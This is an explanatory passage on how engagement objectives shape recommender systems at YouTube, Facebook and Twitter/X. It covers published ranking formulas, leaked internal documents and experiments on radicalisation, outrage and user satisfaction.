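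YouTube has tried to build this kind of planning with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns which actions lead to the highest total reward over time. *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) applies it to one of the models that pick candidates for the ranker. The action is a recommendation, and a neural network summarises the user's history into a state that changes after each interaction. A video that nobody clicks gets no reward, and for the rest the system adds up the reward over the following 4 to 10 hours.

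REINFORCE, the learning algorithm, makes a recommendation more likely in proportion to the reward that followed it. The trouble is that the training data come from older recommenders, which chose what users had a chance to respond to. Chen and colleagues correct for this with

update = [π(a|s) / β(a|s)] × R × ∇log π(a|s)

where π is the probability that the new system recommends video a to a user in state s, β is the probability that the older systems did, and R is the total reward that followed. The last factor is the direction that makes the recommendation more likely. If the old systems rarely showed a video, the ratio gives each of its appearances more weight.

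Chen and colleagues tested the correction in a simulation with ten items, whose rewards ranged from 1 to 10, and an old recommender that showed the worst item ten times as often as the best. Without the correction, the new system learns to recommend each item in proportion to its reward multiplied by how often the old system showed it. By that formula, the best and worst items each get 4.5% of the recommendations. With the correction, the system learns to choose the best item every time.

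A system trained only to get the top video right is still flawed when the page shows many videos. Chen and colleagues therefore multiply the training update for each video by K(1 − π)^(K−1), where K is the number of recommendations on the page and π is the probability that the system recommends that video. With K at 16, the update is about 16 times as strong for a video that the system almost never recommends. The multiplier falls to about 0.56 when the video's probability reaches 20%, and it is practically zero at 50%, which leaves room for other good videos.

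The results in live A/B tests on YouTube were small but informative:

| Change tested | Viewing time | Videos viewed | Other result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First correction | No significant change | +0.53% | Nearly three times the share of picks from outside the top ranks |
| Top-K correction | +0.85% | −0.16% | |

The two rows cannot be added together because, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains, each improvement became the control for the next test.

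Chen and colleagues describe their aim as long-term user satisfaction and test it with viewing time. They took the first row, where users watched more videos in about the same time, to suggest that users were getting more enjoyment. They also counted the second row, where users spent more time on slightly fewer videos, as an improvement. Both interpretations may be right, but if both patterns count as success, it is hard to see what pattern of rising engagement would have counted as failure.

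These trials also don't isolate the benefit of planning, because the new and old versions in each test used the same reward. Ie, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems*, ran the more direct test. They took YouTube's existing homepage ranker and replaced its estimate of immediate engagement with an estimate of long-term value:

value of a video = engagement with it + Σ (probability of choosing each video on the next page × that video's value)

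The formula is recursive, so the system starts with poor estimates and improves them as it observes pairs of consecutive visits. The network had the same structure and inputs as in the production system. Over three weeks, users with the planning version had significantly more engagement time per session than the controls.

What viewers got from it is much less clear. Video B might be the first lecture in a course that the viewer is delighted to find, or it might end on a cliffhanger. In both cases, the planner scores the video by the watch time that follows.

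Planning also gives a system the incentive Russell describes, to change its users in ways that make it easier to keep them watching, but the planning horizon limits this incentive. Chen and colleagues' system can benefit only from changes that increase its reward within hours, and Ie and colleagues capped their system's horizon at a number of days, so neither system is directly rewarded for cultivating a taste over a year.

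The first system's training was also limited because Chen and colleagues corrected only for the current recommendation, to reduce noise. R therefore records what happened when the older recommenders chose the rest of the session. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) extends the correction across several steps, which brings training closer to real planning. Neither YouTube experiment measured whether users' preferences had changed.

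### What YouTube says it optimises now

In 2026 YouTube describes its objective as viewer value, estimated from many signals with no fixed formula. Todd Beaupré, a director at the company, said in a September video that "no metric on its own is a good indicator of value", as quoted by OutlierKit, a seller of tools for video makers. In an interview reported by PPC Land, he said the weight of each signal varies between people and over time for the same person. Time spent may matter more on a television, and likes and dislikes more on a phone, where the buttons are easier to press.

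YouTube's help page on recommendations lists satisfaction surveys among the main signals, alongside watch history, search history and subscriptions. But *Impressions & click-through-rate FAQs*, the company's advice to video makers, still says that YouTube recommends a video if it is relevant and its average view duration suggests that viewers find it interesting. A system can use both survey responses and view duration, but YouTube has never published the weights it gives them, so outsiders can't tell how much a bad survey score counts against a video that people watch for a long time.

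YouTube also still uses watch hours to decide which creators get paid. From February 2027, makers of longer videos will need 8,000 hours of public viewing in a year to meet the partner programme's requirement, up from 4,000, according to MediaPost's *How Google, OpenAI Cite YouTube Videos Differently*. Even a system that ranks videos by satisfaction will therefore be selecting from videos whose makers need watch time to qualify.

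### Did the objective radicalise viewers?

The most serious charge against the watch-time objective is that it turned people into extremists. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci made this argument famous in a 2018 New York Times column, "YouTube, the Great Radicalizer". Tufekci argued that the recommender offers ever more extreme versions of whatever someone is watching because this keeps them watching. The result is a rabbit hole, in which recommendations keep narrowing to one kind of content because the user engaged with it.

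In January 2019 YouTube announced that it would recommend less "borderline" content, which comes close to breaking its rules. According to Goodrow, recommended viewing of such content from channels people did not subscribe to fell by 70% in the United States. The figure comes from the company and covers only this kind of viewing. The change could only have removed so much of it if the recommender had been supplying it before.

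Goodrow denies that extreme material was good for the objective. When YouTube demoted salacious and tabloid-style videos, watch time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months. If that generalises, the recommender had been losing viewers by promoting these videos, so it was optimising badly rather than ruthlessly, as Tufekci suggests. But a result for tabloid-style videos may not apply to political extremism. Goodrow also says that borderline videos are no more engaging than others on average, but the average is the wrong measure for a personalised feed, because a video that bores almost everyone can still hold a few thousand people for hours.

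Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues (2020) provided the best-known evidence for radicalisation in *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube*. They collected 330,925 videos from 349 channels and sorted the channels into three political groups and a comparison group of mainstream media. The "Intellectual Dark Web" consisted of controversial academics and podcasters, the "alt-lite" flirted with white nationalist ideas, and the "alt-right" embraced them. They tracked individual accounts across more than 72 million comments and found that the three political groups' audiences increasingly overlapped, and that many people who commented on alt-right videos had earlier commented on videos from the two milder groups.

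This is good evidence that some people moved, and it covers years before the 2019 changes. It can't show why they moved, since they might have followed a recommendation, a link from a friend or a favourite host who appeared on someone else's show. Commenters are also unusual viewers, and working backwards from those who reached the alt-right gives little indication of how many viewers of milder channels ever did.

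Ribeiro and colleagues examined the recommender separately, collecting more than 2 million recommendations between May and July 2019. Alt-lite videos were easy to reach from Intellectual Dark Web channels, but the researchers could reach alt-right videos only through recommended channels, not recommended videos. They didn't use personalised accounts, and YouTube had already begun demoting borderline content, so the system they tested was not the one viewers used in 2016.

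In *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2021) used browsing records to study what 309,813 Americans watched from 2016 to 2019. The far-right audience was small and stable. The audience for "anti-woke" channels grew, but these channels did not clearly lead viewers to the far right. People's political viewing on YouTube resembled their browsing elsewhere on the web.

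This study is much stronger evidence against the radicalisation story, partly because three of its four years precede the 2019 changes. If the recommender had been converting large numbers of viewers, the far-right audience should have grown, but it stayed stable. However, the records show which pages people opened, not what YouTube recommended on them. The audience could also have stayed stable because some people left while others joined, and a panel built to represent the country may contain too few converts to detect.

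Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2024) later used bots to separate the recommender's influence from the user's. The bots replayed real users' viewing histories and then followed recommendations by fixed rules. On average, they then watched less partisan content than the people they imitated, especially when those people were heavy consumers of partisan videos. Real users were seeking out such material. These results apply to a recommender that YouTube had already altered.

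Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether slanted recommendations change minds, in a study published in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences. In four randomised experiments, nearly 9,000 people used a site built to look like YouTube, which showed real YouTube videos. The researchers gave some participants balanced recommendations and others slanted ones. Even heavy-handed slanting had only limited effects on opinions about policy.

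Random assignment makes this the strongest evidence on cause and effect, but only for a single short sitting. The experiments could not detect an effect that builds up over months, or one that is large in one viewer out of a thousand and absent in the rest. They also measured views on ordinary policy questions, and a slight shift on the minimum wage is very different from adopting alt-right views.

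In 2020, Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2023), a different group from the YouTube engineers, recorded the recommendations that 1,181 Americans saw and the videos they watched. About 6% watched anything from an extremist channel, and 0.6% accounted for about 80% of the time spent on such channels. These viewers tended to have high scores for racial and gender resentment in earlier surveys. They mostly reached the videos through subscriptions and links from other sites, and people who did not subscribe to these channels rarely saw recommendations for them.

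This is strong evidence against the rabbit hole theory for 2020, but weaker evidence about how the audience formed, because nobody outside YouTube has comparable records of what the recommender showed real users before 2019. Someone who found an extremist channel through a recommendation in 2017 and subscribed would appear in the 2020 data as a subscriber who had sought it out.

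## Facebook: the "meaningful social interactions" score

Unlike YouTube, which surveyed viewers to correct for the flaws in watch time, Facebook used conversation as its stand-in for satisfaction. In January 2018 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the News Feed, the ranked list of posts people see when they open the site, would favour posts that got friends and family interacting. He cited research suggesting that passively watching videos was worse for people's well-being than connecting with other people. He also said he expected time on Facebook and some measures of engagement to fall.

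Internal documents leaked in 2021 by Frances Haugen, a former product manager, show that the company also wanted to reverse a decline in user activity. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, reported that comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and that people had been writing fewer original posts for years. Facebook's data scientists "never really figured out why", though they suspected that professional video was part of the problem. In an internal training video, an employee connected the two motives, saying that people would probably leave the app if it was bad for them. That gives a company some reason to look after its users, but in Kleinberg and colleagues' model a feed can get a good deal worse before anyone leaves.

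### Building the score

Facebook settled on the new goal in November 2017 and had a first version of the score by the end of the year. Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* describes how staff chose the weights in little more than a month. They surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. They also used experiments in which some posts got extra likes or comments to predict how many more original posts people would write.

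The weights therefore mixed what users said was meaningful with what would make them post more, and the company called the result "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. Jenna Burrell, of the research organisation Data & Society, pointed out to Metz that the staff's account didn't mention asking users about the content of posts or comments. Someone can value comments from friends in general without valuing one that insults them.

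Facebook replied that a lot of research had gone into the score and that it had run three tests on a subset of users before launch. It also denied that the score was a "sea change", because likes, comments and shares had counted before.

These were the main weights at launch:

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction (love, haha, wow, sad or angry) | 5 |
| Reshare without added text | 5 |
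| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

A comment was significant if it had at least five different tokens, which are roughly words. Metz agrees with Hagey and Horwitz on all these figures, but Metz puts replies to event invitations at 15 points, while Hagey and Horwitz put them at up to 30. Shorter comments also counted. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) reports that even a comment that was just a full stop was worth 15 likes until 2020.

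Facebook could then multiply the points by a number based on how close the people interacting were. The multiplier was 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

The points measure interactions that have already happened, so to order a feed, the ranker has to predict which interactions each post will receive, much as X's ranker predicts replies and likes. The calculation below skips the prediction and scores two invented posts on the interactions they eventually received. One is a photo of a finished garden shed, and the other claims that the council is about to ban wood stoves.

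| | Shed: number | Shed: points | Stoves: number | Stoves: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likes | 100 | 100 | 20 | 20 |
| Emoji reactions | 10 (love) | 50 | 20 (angry) | 100 |
| Reshares without text | 0 | 0 | 6 | 30 |
| Significant comments | 3 | 90 | 20 | 600 |
| Total | 113 | 240 | 66 | 750 |

The stove post gets three times the points from little more than half as many interactions. Nearly all of its lead comes from the comments, and it would still score far higher if angry reactions counted for nothing. Two neighbours might have written all twenty comments, ten each. According to *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, a list of the leaked documents by Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, Facebook's staff later worked on removing bullying and "excessive comments" from the metric, so the original score presumably included them.

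The closeness multiplier offers some protection. If the people arguing about stoves are all strangers to one another, the stove post's score falls to 225 and it ranks below the shed post, assuming that the shed's admirers are friends, whose interactions count in full. If they belong to the same town group, the stove post scores 375 and still ranks higher. The multiplier does not lower the scores of quarrels between friends and relatives. In *Our Position on Polarization and Elections*, a 2021 memo to staff, Facebook accepted that the change made people more likely to see posts from a "rogue uncle" with extreme views. The company responded that "that's life" and pointed to its tools for removing hateful content.

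### What staff found after the launch

The score affected engagement roughly as the company wanted. Hagey and Horwitz report that in tests in August 2018, comments were falling more slowly and daily use had mostly improved, while time on the platform had declined, as Zuckerberg predicted. According to a 2019 internal note reported by Metz, the score increased daily users, revenue and time spent looking at the News Feed. The two accounts seem to conflict about time spent, perhaps because one covers the whole platform and the other only the feed. The score also reduced daily use on Android phones in India, and by September 2018 Facebook was mixing in more recommended video in 11 countries.

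Facebook's data scientists surveyed users repeatedly in the summer of 2018, and many felt that their feeds had got worse. People did find posts from close connections more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances, but Hagey and Horwitz concluded that the harm from giving comments and reshares extra weight was greater than this benefit.

In November 2018 a researcher circulated a memo titled "Does Facebook reward outrage?" The researcher had found that BuzzFeed links got more clicks when they had more negative comments, and that the same was true for 13 other popular publishers and domains. This correlation doesn't show that either caused the other, since a scandal can attract both clicks and angry comments.

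Reshares worried staff even more. Researchers wrote in internal memos that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were "inordinately prevalent" among them. The ranker also promoted reshares in a way the simple points table doesn't capture. One part, "downstream MSI", predicted whether people further along a chain of reshares would comment or share in turn. Someone with no interest in arguing about wood stoves might therefore see the post partly because the ranker predicted that their friends would argue about it if it was passed on to them.

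Early tests showed that weakening this prediction for civic and health posts reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on such problems, proposed extending it to other posts. According to her memo about the meeting, Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea, but "We wouldn’t launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

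Facebook had introduced MSI to measure whether interactions were good for people. Its staff then brought evidence that part of the formula was spreading harmful material. If Stepanov's account is accurate, the proposed fix still had to avoid lowering the MSI score.

In *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, Facebook staff announced a month-long trial that would remove the downstream prediction for all content in most of the countries the company considered most at risk, excluding the United States. They wanted to include all content because the software that identified civic posts missed many of them in those countries. Other users in the trial would get feeds that slowed down fast-moving reshares, or demoted posts that had already passed through at least two reshares.

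Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, told Hagey and Horwitz that people will exploit any optimisation, and that Facebook had an integrity team to find and limit the damage. In August 2021 the company said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts. Backstrom said that for sensitive topics such as politics, the downsides of engagement-based metrics outweighed the benefits, which conceded much of what staff had been saying since 2018.

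### The angry reaction goes from five points to zero

Before the launch, an employee asked colleagues whether counting each emoji reaction as five likes would fill the feed with controversy. According to a report on Canal Meio, the employee compared a post about buying a coffee, which might get a few likes, with one about a political figure punching another, which would get angry reactions and perhaps five times the distribution. Colleagues replied that this could happen, and that the company was working to avoid promoting "engagement bait".

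In 2018, Facebook cut the weight of every emoji reaction to four times that of a like. The following year, its data scientists found that angry reactions were much more frequent on misinformation, toxic political posts and low-quality news. The ranking system also counted angry reactions meant as complaints as requests for similar posts. Zuckerberg had once told a user who wanted a dislike button to use the angry face, but a researcher observed in December 2019 that Facebook was counting that face as four times as important as a like.

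Staff proposed giving emotions different weights, but the company dropped a worldwide version of the plan at the last minute. It had good reason to hesitate. Some employees argued that anger is a basic human emotion, and that posts which provoke it may be essential to protests against corrupt governments. In 2020 Facebook cut the weight of every reaction to 1.5 likes, and that September it cut the weight of the angry reaction to zero. Staff also considered public relations, asking the communications department whether zero or 0.5 would be "more externally defendable".

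Merrill and Oremus report that after the change, the company's data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, while their activity on Facebook was unaffected. The earlier weight looks more like a bad setting than a trade of users' welfare for engagement, because removing it did the company no measurable harm. In the same overhaul, Facebook also stopped counting single-character comments and raised the weight of love reactions, so the zero weight on angry reactions may not explain all of the improvement. A spokesperson said that the company was still working to understand which content creates negative experiences, including posts with a disproportionate number of angry reactions.

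The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objected that the angry face had little influence because people used love 25 to 30 times as often. In a typical week, people clicked like 63 billion times, love 11 billion times and angry 429 million times, according to a 2020 document. At the launch weights, angry would have supplied under 2% of the points from those three buttons. This is a fair objection to any suggestion that anger drove Facebook's ranking as a whole. But a ranker compares individual posts, and angry clicks clustered on particular kinds of posts, so a small share of the total could still decide which political posts reached the top.

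Facebook tried to push harmful posts down by reducing their scores, but in 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit. An average post scored a few hundred, but a few reached as much as a billion, so halving their scores still left them far above ordinary posts. Facebook also gave live videos a weight of up to 600 to encourage people to make them, and capped this at 60 only after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021.

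### Authors who learn what the ranker likes

The discussion so far concerns selection, where the ranker places an existing post about a wood stove above an existing post about a shed. Harm can also come through adaptation, where people notice that posts about wood stoves do well and write more of them. *Social Drivers and Algorithmic Mechanisms on Digital Media* explains adaptation as a feedback loop in which people seek attention and so repeat whatever the algorithm rewards.

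The best-known complaint came from Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, who emailed a senior Facebook official in autumn 2018. A BuzzFeed post about things that "almost all white people" are guilty of saying had received 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people arguing about race, while its posts about animals and self-care did poorly. Peretti wrote that his staff felt pressure to "make bad content or underperform". He had a commercial reason to complain, since BuzzFeed had lost 13% of its traffic in the first half of that year. But Facebook's data scientists took the complaint seriously in their own memos.

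Political parties told Facebook much the same. In an April 2019 report on a research trip to Europe, company researchers wrote that one Polish party's social media team estimated its share of negative posts had risen from 50% to 80% because of the algorithm. Polish parties described a "social civil war" online, according to Stars and Stripes (2021). Parties in Spain said they tried not to attack their opponents but "you use what works".

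The parties that gave these estimates had a motive to blame the algorithm rather than themselves, and nobody appears to have checked the estimates against the posts. They are still fairly good evidence, because the parties were admitting to behaviour that reflected badly on them and researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India. Hagey and Horwitz also cite a 43% rise in insults and threats on Spanish political pages. This is weaker evidence, because the period begins with the clashes over Catalan independence in autumn 2017, which could have caused the rise on their own.

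Data from outside the company are consistent with this account but don't prove it. Nieman Lab's *One year in, Facebook’s big algorithm change* (2019) cites data from the tracking firm NewsWhip showing that engagement with content on Facebook was 50% higher in early 2019 than in 2018, and that "angry" was the top reaction to political stories. Nieman Lab acknowledged that the same stories might have risen anyway. A later study followed local US party pages on both Facebook and Twitter. Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say* reports that engagement with Republican pages rose on Facebook after the change but not on Twitter. Kevin Reuning, one of the researchers, said they couldn't establish the cause without seeing the algorithm. Even if the score caused the rise, the ranker could have spread the same sort of posts more widely without the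 parties changing what they wrote.

Facebook responded publicly, "Is a ranking change the source of the world's divisions? No." In its memo to staff, it argued that polarisation in America began decades before social media, that polarisation has fallen in some countries where social media is popular, and that polarising content also circulates on messaging apps with no ranking. These are good arguments against blaming Facebook for polarisation as a whole, but they don't address the narrower charge that its score gave publishers and parties a reason to be nastier.

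Adaptation greatly affects how to test a ranker. The table below assumes that a ranker shows negative posts twice as often as positive ones, which is an invented figure, and that a party moves from 50% to 80% negative posts, as the Polish team said it did. It gives the percentage of the party's posts in a user's feed that are negative.

| | Before the party adapts | After the party adapts |
|---|---|---|
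| Chronological feed | 50% | 80% |
| Ranked feed | 67% | 89% |

A researcher who switches some users to a chronological feed after the party has adapted will find a difference of 9 percentage points, but the full change since before the ranker was introduced is 39 points. The experiment misses most of that change because the users with chronological feeds are reading posts that the party wrote to suit the ranker that other users still have.

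### Three months with a chronological feed

Guess, Malhotra, Pan and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind during the 2020 US election and published it in Science in 2023 as *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* They recruited adult American users with invitations at the top of their Facebook and Instagram feeds. From 24 September to 23 December, a randomly chosen group saw the newest posts first while the rest kept the normal ranking.

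Meta, Facebook's parent company, worked with the academics on the project. It could reject study designs only for legal, privacy or practical reasons and could not censor findings, according to the Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023). *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) quotes Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, who judged the studies rigorous but said that Meta had set the agenda in ways that affected the researchers' independence.

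The participants were unusually heavy users. Those who kept the ranked feed spent 73% more time on Facebook each day than the average American monthly user, while those with the chronological feed spent 37% more. Removing the ranking therefore cut time on Facebook by about a fifth. It also reduced likes, comments and reshares, and participants shifted some of the saved time to TikTok and YouTube.

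The content of their Facebook feeds also changed. The chronological figures in the table come from applying the reported percentage changes to the average for each kind of content.

| Share of Facebook feed | Ranked | Chronological | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political content | 13.5% | 15.6% | +15.2% |
| Untrustworthy sources | 2.6% | 4.4% | +68.8% |
| Uncivil content | 3.2% | 1.8% | −43% |

The ranked feed contained far more incivility, as critics of the score would expect, but less political content and much less content from untrustworthy sources. Guess and colleagues found no significant change in political knowledge or in polarisation, whether measured as disagreement on issues or dislike of the other party.

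In a companion experiment, the researchers removed reshared posts from people's Facebook feeds. This cut content from untrustworthy sources by 30.6% and political news by more than half. The result partly supports the staff memos about reshares, but Guess noted that reshares contained more trustworthy news than untrustworthy news. People who saw no reshares knew less about the news afterwards. Their polarisation did not detectably change in this experiment either.

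These experiments are strong evidence that changing one person's feed for three months during an American presidential campaign does little to that person's politics, but much weaker evidence about the 2018 score. Guess and colleagues suggested that three months may be too short, and that participants' friends were still using ranked feeds and passing on what they found there. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* adds that the design leaves out adaptation, the possibility that rankers change what people write.

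The ranked feed in the study was also one that Facebook had partly repaired. Facebook had weakened the downstream prediction for civic and health posts that spring, and it planned to reduce the angry reaction's weight to zero around 1 October, a week into the experiment.

Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, pointed out that Guess and colleagues had not reported 63 temporary "break glass" measures that Meta introduced around the election, some of which demoted unreliable news. Using a different set of Meta's data, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% after the election. They argued that the emergency measures could explain a considerable part of the ranked feed's advantage, and that readers might wrongly credit the ordinary algorithm with suppressing misinformation.

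The ranked feed had 40.9% less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed, which is equivalent to the chronological feed having 68.8% more. If the emergency measures cut the ranked feed's share by 24% for the whole experiment, then without them it would still have had about 22% less than the chronological feed. On that assumption, the measures explain nearly half of the gap. This estimate is rough because the two studies define untrustworthy sources differently and the measures were not constant. *We Know a Little About Meta’s “Break Glass” Measures* (Jackson, 2024) describes twelve of them from a leaked congressional memo that Jackson helped to write, and Facebook switched several off by early December.

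The criticism also weakens the finding on polarisation, because a temporarily calmer ranked feed would be closer to the chronological one in how much provocative content it showed. An editorial in *Science* acknowledged that the measures might have affected the paper's conclusions, according to Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*.

Guess and colleagues stood by their methods and results. They pointed out that they had presented the findings with more nuance than Meta had, and had already acknowledged in their paper that a different ranking system might have produced different results. In its 2021 memo, Facebook defended the measures themselves by saying that they were blunt tools for a crisis, that they also suppressed many innocent posts, and that it had announced them publicly at the time. It had not published a full list with dates, which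 anyone would need to work out how the experiment's ranked feed differed from the usual one.

In 2020 the ranked feed showed less content from untrustworthy sources than the chronological feed did, but this may no longer be true. In January 2025 Meta told its ranking teams to stop penalising misinformation, according to Platformer's *Meta just flipped the switch that prevents misinformation from spreading*.

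## Twitter and X: comparing the engagement feed with what users say they want

The main Facebook experiments depended on Meta's cooperation. Researchers studying Twitter, which Elon Musk bought in 2022 and renamed X in 2023, have often worked without the company's help by paying users to install a browser extension. The extension records which posts the ranking algorithm shows each user, and the researchers can then ask users whether they wanted to see those posts. They have found that engagement and stated preference differ slightly across the whole feed and more for political posts.

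### The published weights

In March 2023 Twitter became the first major platform to publish its engagement formula. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm*, Narayanan explains that Twitter had to publish the formula separately from the code it released, because the company changes the weights too often to keep them in the code.

In the first version, a reply counted for 27 times as much as a retweet and 54 times as much as a like, according to *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, from New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics (CSMaP). Jeff Allen, a former Facebook data scientist, noticed that this resembled Facebook's MSI score. Twitter soon halved the weight on replies. The table compares some of the revised weights with those X published in August 2026. The revised weights are from Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation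 Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* and *Twitter Ranking Factors & Process 2023* (2023), which copied them from Twitter's file.

| Predicted action | 2023, revised | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 |
| Negative feedback, such as "not interested" | −74 | −43.2 |
| Report | −369 | −234 |

The imaginary political jibe, which outscored a holiday photo by two to one under the 2026 weights, would have outscored it by more than three to one under the 2023 weights. This comparison leaves out link copying, which had no weight in 2023. The 2023 formula gave 75 points for a reply that the tweet's author then engaged with, so it particularly favoured tweets that started a back-and-forth.

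Narayanan liked two things about the 2023 formula. It penalised negative feedback heavily, which let users improve their feeds by complaining, and it did not predict whether someone would pause on a tweet while scrolling. He argued that rewarding pauses promotes trashy content that people can't help staring at. X has since started rewarding them. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* reports that the 2026 ranker makes about sixty predictions for each post, including how many seconds the user will look at it, and adds 0.004 points per predicted second. This reward is small, since 125 predicted seconds add only as many points as a like predicted with certainty.

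The predictions now come from a version of Grok, the language model built by Musk's company xAI. X published this ranker in January 2026, and Antipov reports that the company added the working weights on 13 August. In the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, Gregor Wiedemann argues that the release is less transparent than it looks. He says earlier code revealed a preference for Musk's own posts, but a trained model now selects the posts. If that model favours someone, the code may not show it.

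X has also kept changing the weights. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Mick, a user who reads each release, puts the penalty for "not interested" at −55.72 in early December and the weight for a like at 0.708. The penalty had grown since August, but the weight for a like had grown faster, so a predicted "not interested" cancelled about 79 predicted likes, down from 86 in August. X had also built labels that remove the points for predicted replies from posts that fish for them. Mick could not confirm that the labels were live, because one switch is missing from the public code.

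The experiments on users described below all ran in 2023 and 2024, before X released the Grok-based ranker. They are evidence about its predecessors.

### Twenty tweets, rated one at a time

In February 2023, a few weeks before Twitter published its formula, Smitha Milli, Micah Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 American users for the audit they describe in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the ranker would have shown each person and covered the page so they couldn't read them yet. At the same time, the researchers fetched the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order, without being told which timeline each came from.

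For every tweet, participants judged how angry, sad, anxious and happy its author was, and how the tweet made them feel. They also said whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter. If they considered a tweet political, they also answered questions about its slant, whether it expressed hostility towards the other side, and how it changed their view of each side.

The table gives the difference between the algorithmic and chronological timelines in standard deviations, which measure how much the ratings vary from tweet to tweet.

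| Rating | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Hostility towards the other side | not asked | +0.24 |
| Reader's view of the other side | not asked | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like it | +0.06 | −0.18 |

If the ratings followed a bell curve, an average tweet in the algorithmic timeline would be angrier than about 68% of the tweets in the chronological one, and an average political tweet would be angrier than 77%. These are large differences for ranking to produce, given that the chronological timeline already reflects people's choices about whom to follow. Milli, Carroll and colleagues also had GPT-4, a language model, label the tweets' emotions and hostility, and the results were broadly similar to those from the readers' ratings.

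The last row shows the direct test of satisfaction, and the result doesn't fully support either side of the argument. Users preferred the algorithm's choices overall, but so slightly that, on the same bell curve, an average algorithmic tweet would beat only 52% of chronological ones. Twitter's internal A/B tests had found that the algorithmic feed makes people spend more time on the platform, so the extra engagement came with almost no extra satisfaction. For political tweets, users preferred the chronological ones to the algorithm's choices.

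Only the audit's findings on political tweets can therefore be cited as evidence that people dislike algorithmic feeds. The survey's wording may also have favoured the chronological timeline, because it asked about tweets like those of a named author, and participants had chosen to follow every author in that timeline.

The algorithm made readers feel more of all four emotions measured, including happiness, which rose by 0.12 standard deviations. The researchers had predicted that it would leave readers happier and less angry, because a company that tests for return visits should favour pleasant feelings. The ranker seems to have selected for strong feelings of any kind, and in politics these were mostly anger.

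The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users as a whole, and rating twenty tweets in a survey is not much like scrolling past them. The chronological timeline was also an imperfect baseline. As in the Facebook experiment, the people posting may already have adapted to the ranker, and participants may have followed some accounts because the ranker suggested them. Both would make the audit understate the long-term effects of ranking.

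### A feed built from the answers

Milli, Carroll and colleagues then used the survey answers to build a third timeline. They gave each of a user's roughly twenty tweets a score of 1 if the user wanted more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they didn't, and kept the ten with the highest scores, breaking ties at random.

The timeline based on what users said they wanted contained less anger, sadness, anxiety, partisan content and hostility than the engagement timeline, and more happiness. But nearly all of the fall in partisan content came from showing fewer tweets by the other political side. The fall in hostility came from showing fewer attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side were about as common in both timelines.

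Suppose a Democrat's feed contains three tweets attacking Democrats and three attacking Republicans, and the Democrat says they want to see only the ones attacking Republicans. The new feed has half as many hostile tweets, but all of them attack Republicans. The stated-preference timeline also did not do significantly better than the engagement timeline on how tweets made readers feel about either side.

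The increased exposure to the reader's own side may be partly due to the study's design. A platform can choose from thousands of tweets, and people might welcome polite ones from their opponents, but the researchers had only about twenty per person, half of them chosen for engagement. When they broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility, the timeline contained much less hostility and did not increase exposure to the reader's own side. But the test also favoured stated preference by using each person's real answers, most of which a platform would have to predict.

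### Trusting answers or behaviour

Economists traditionally trust what people do more than what they say. Survey answers have little consequence for respondents, who may choose the ones that sound respectable. If participants in the audit said they did not want angry political tweets only to look civilised, part of the measured gap between engagement and satisfaction would not be real.

If users had answered to look civilised, they would presumably have rejected attacks on their opponents as well as on their own side, but they did not. They also seem to prefer their own side even on reflection. Milli, Carroll and colleagues contrast their result with work on Facebook by Agan and others, who defined groups by race or religion and found that ranking by stated preference reduced exposure to the user's own group. People may be embarrassed by an automatic preference for their own race but comfortable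 preferring their own party.

"Behaviour" also covers actions with very different meanings. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, collected the feeds of 715 American users in September and October 2024. They asked participants about their personal values, such as tradition, caring and security, and used a language model to label the values that posts expressed. They compared participants' values with those in their feeds using a rank correlation, which runs from 1 for identical orderings to −1 for opposite ones.

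| Compared with the user's own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Values the algorithm amplified | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Values in posts the user liked | +0.25 | +0.22 |
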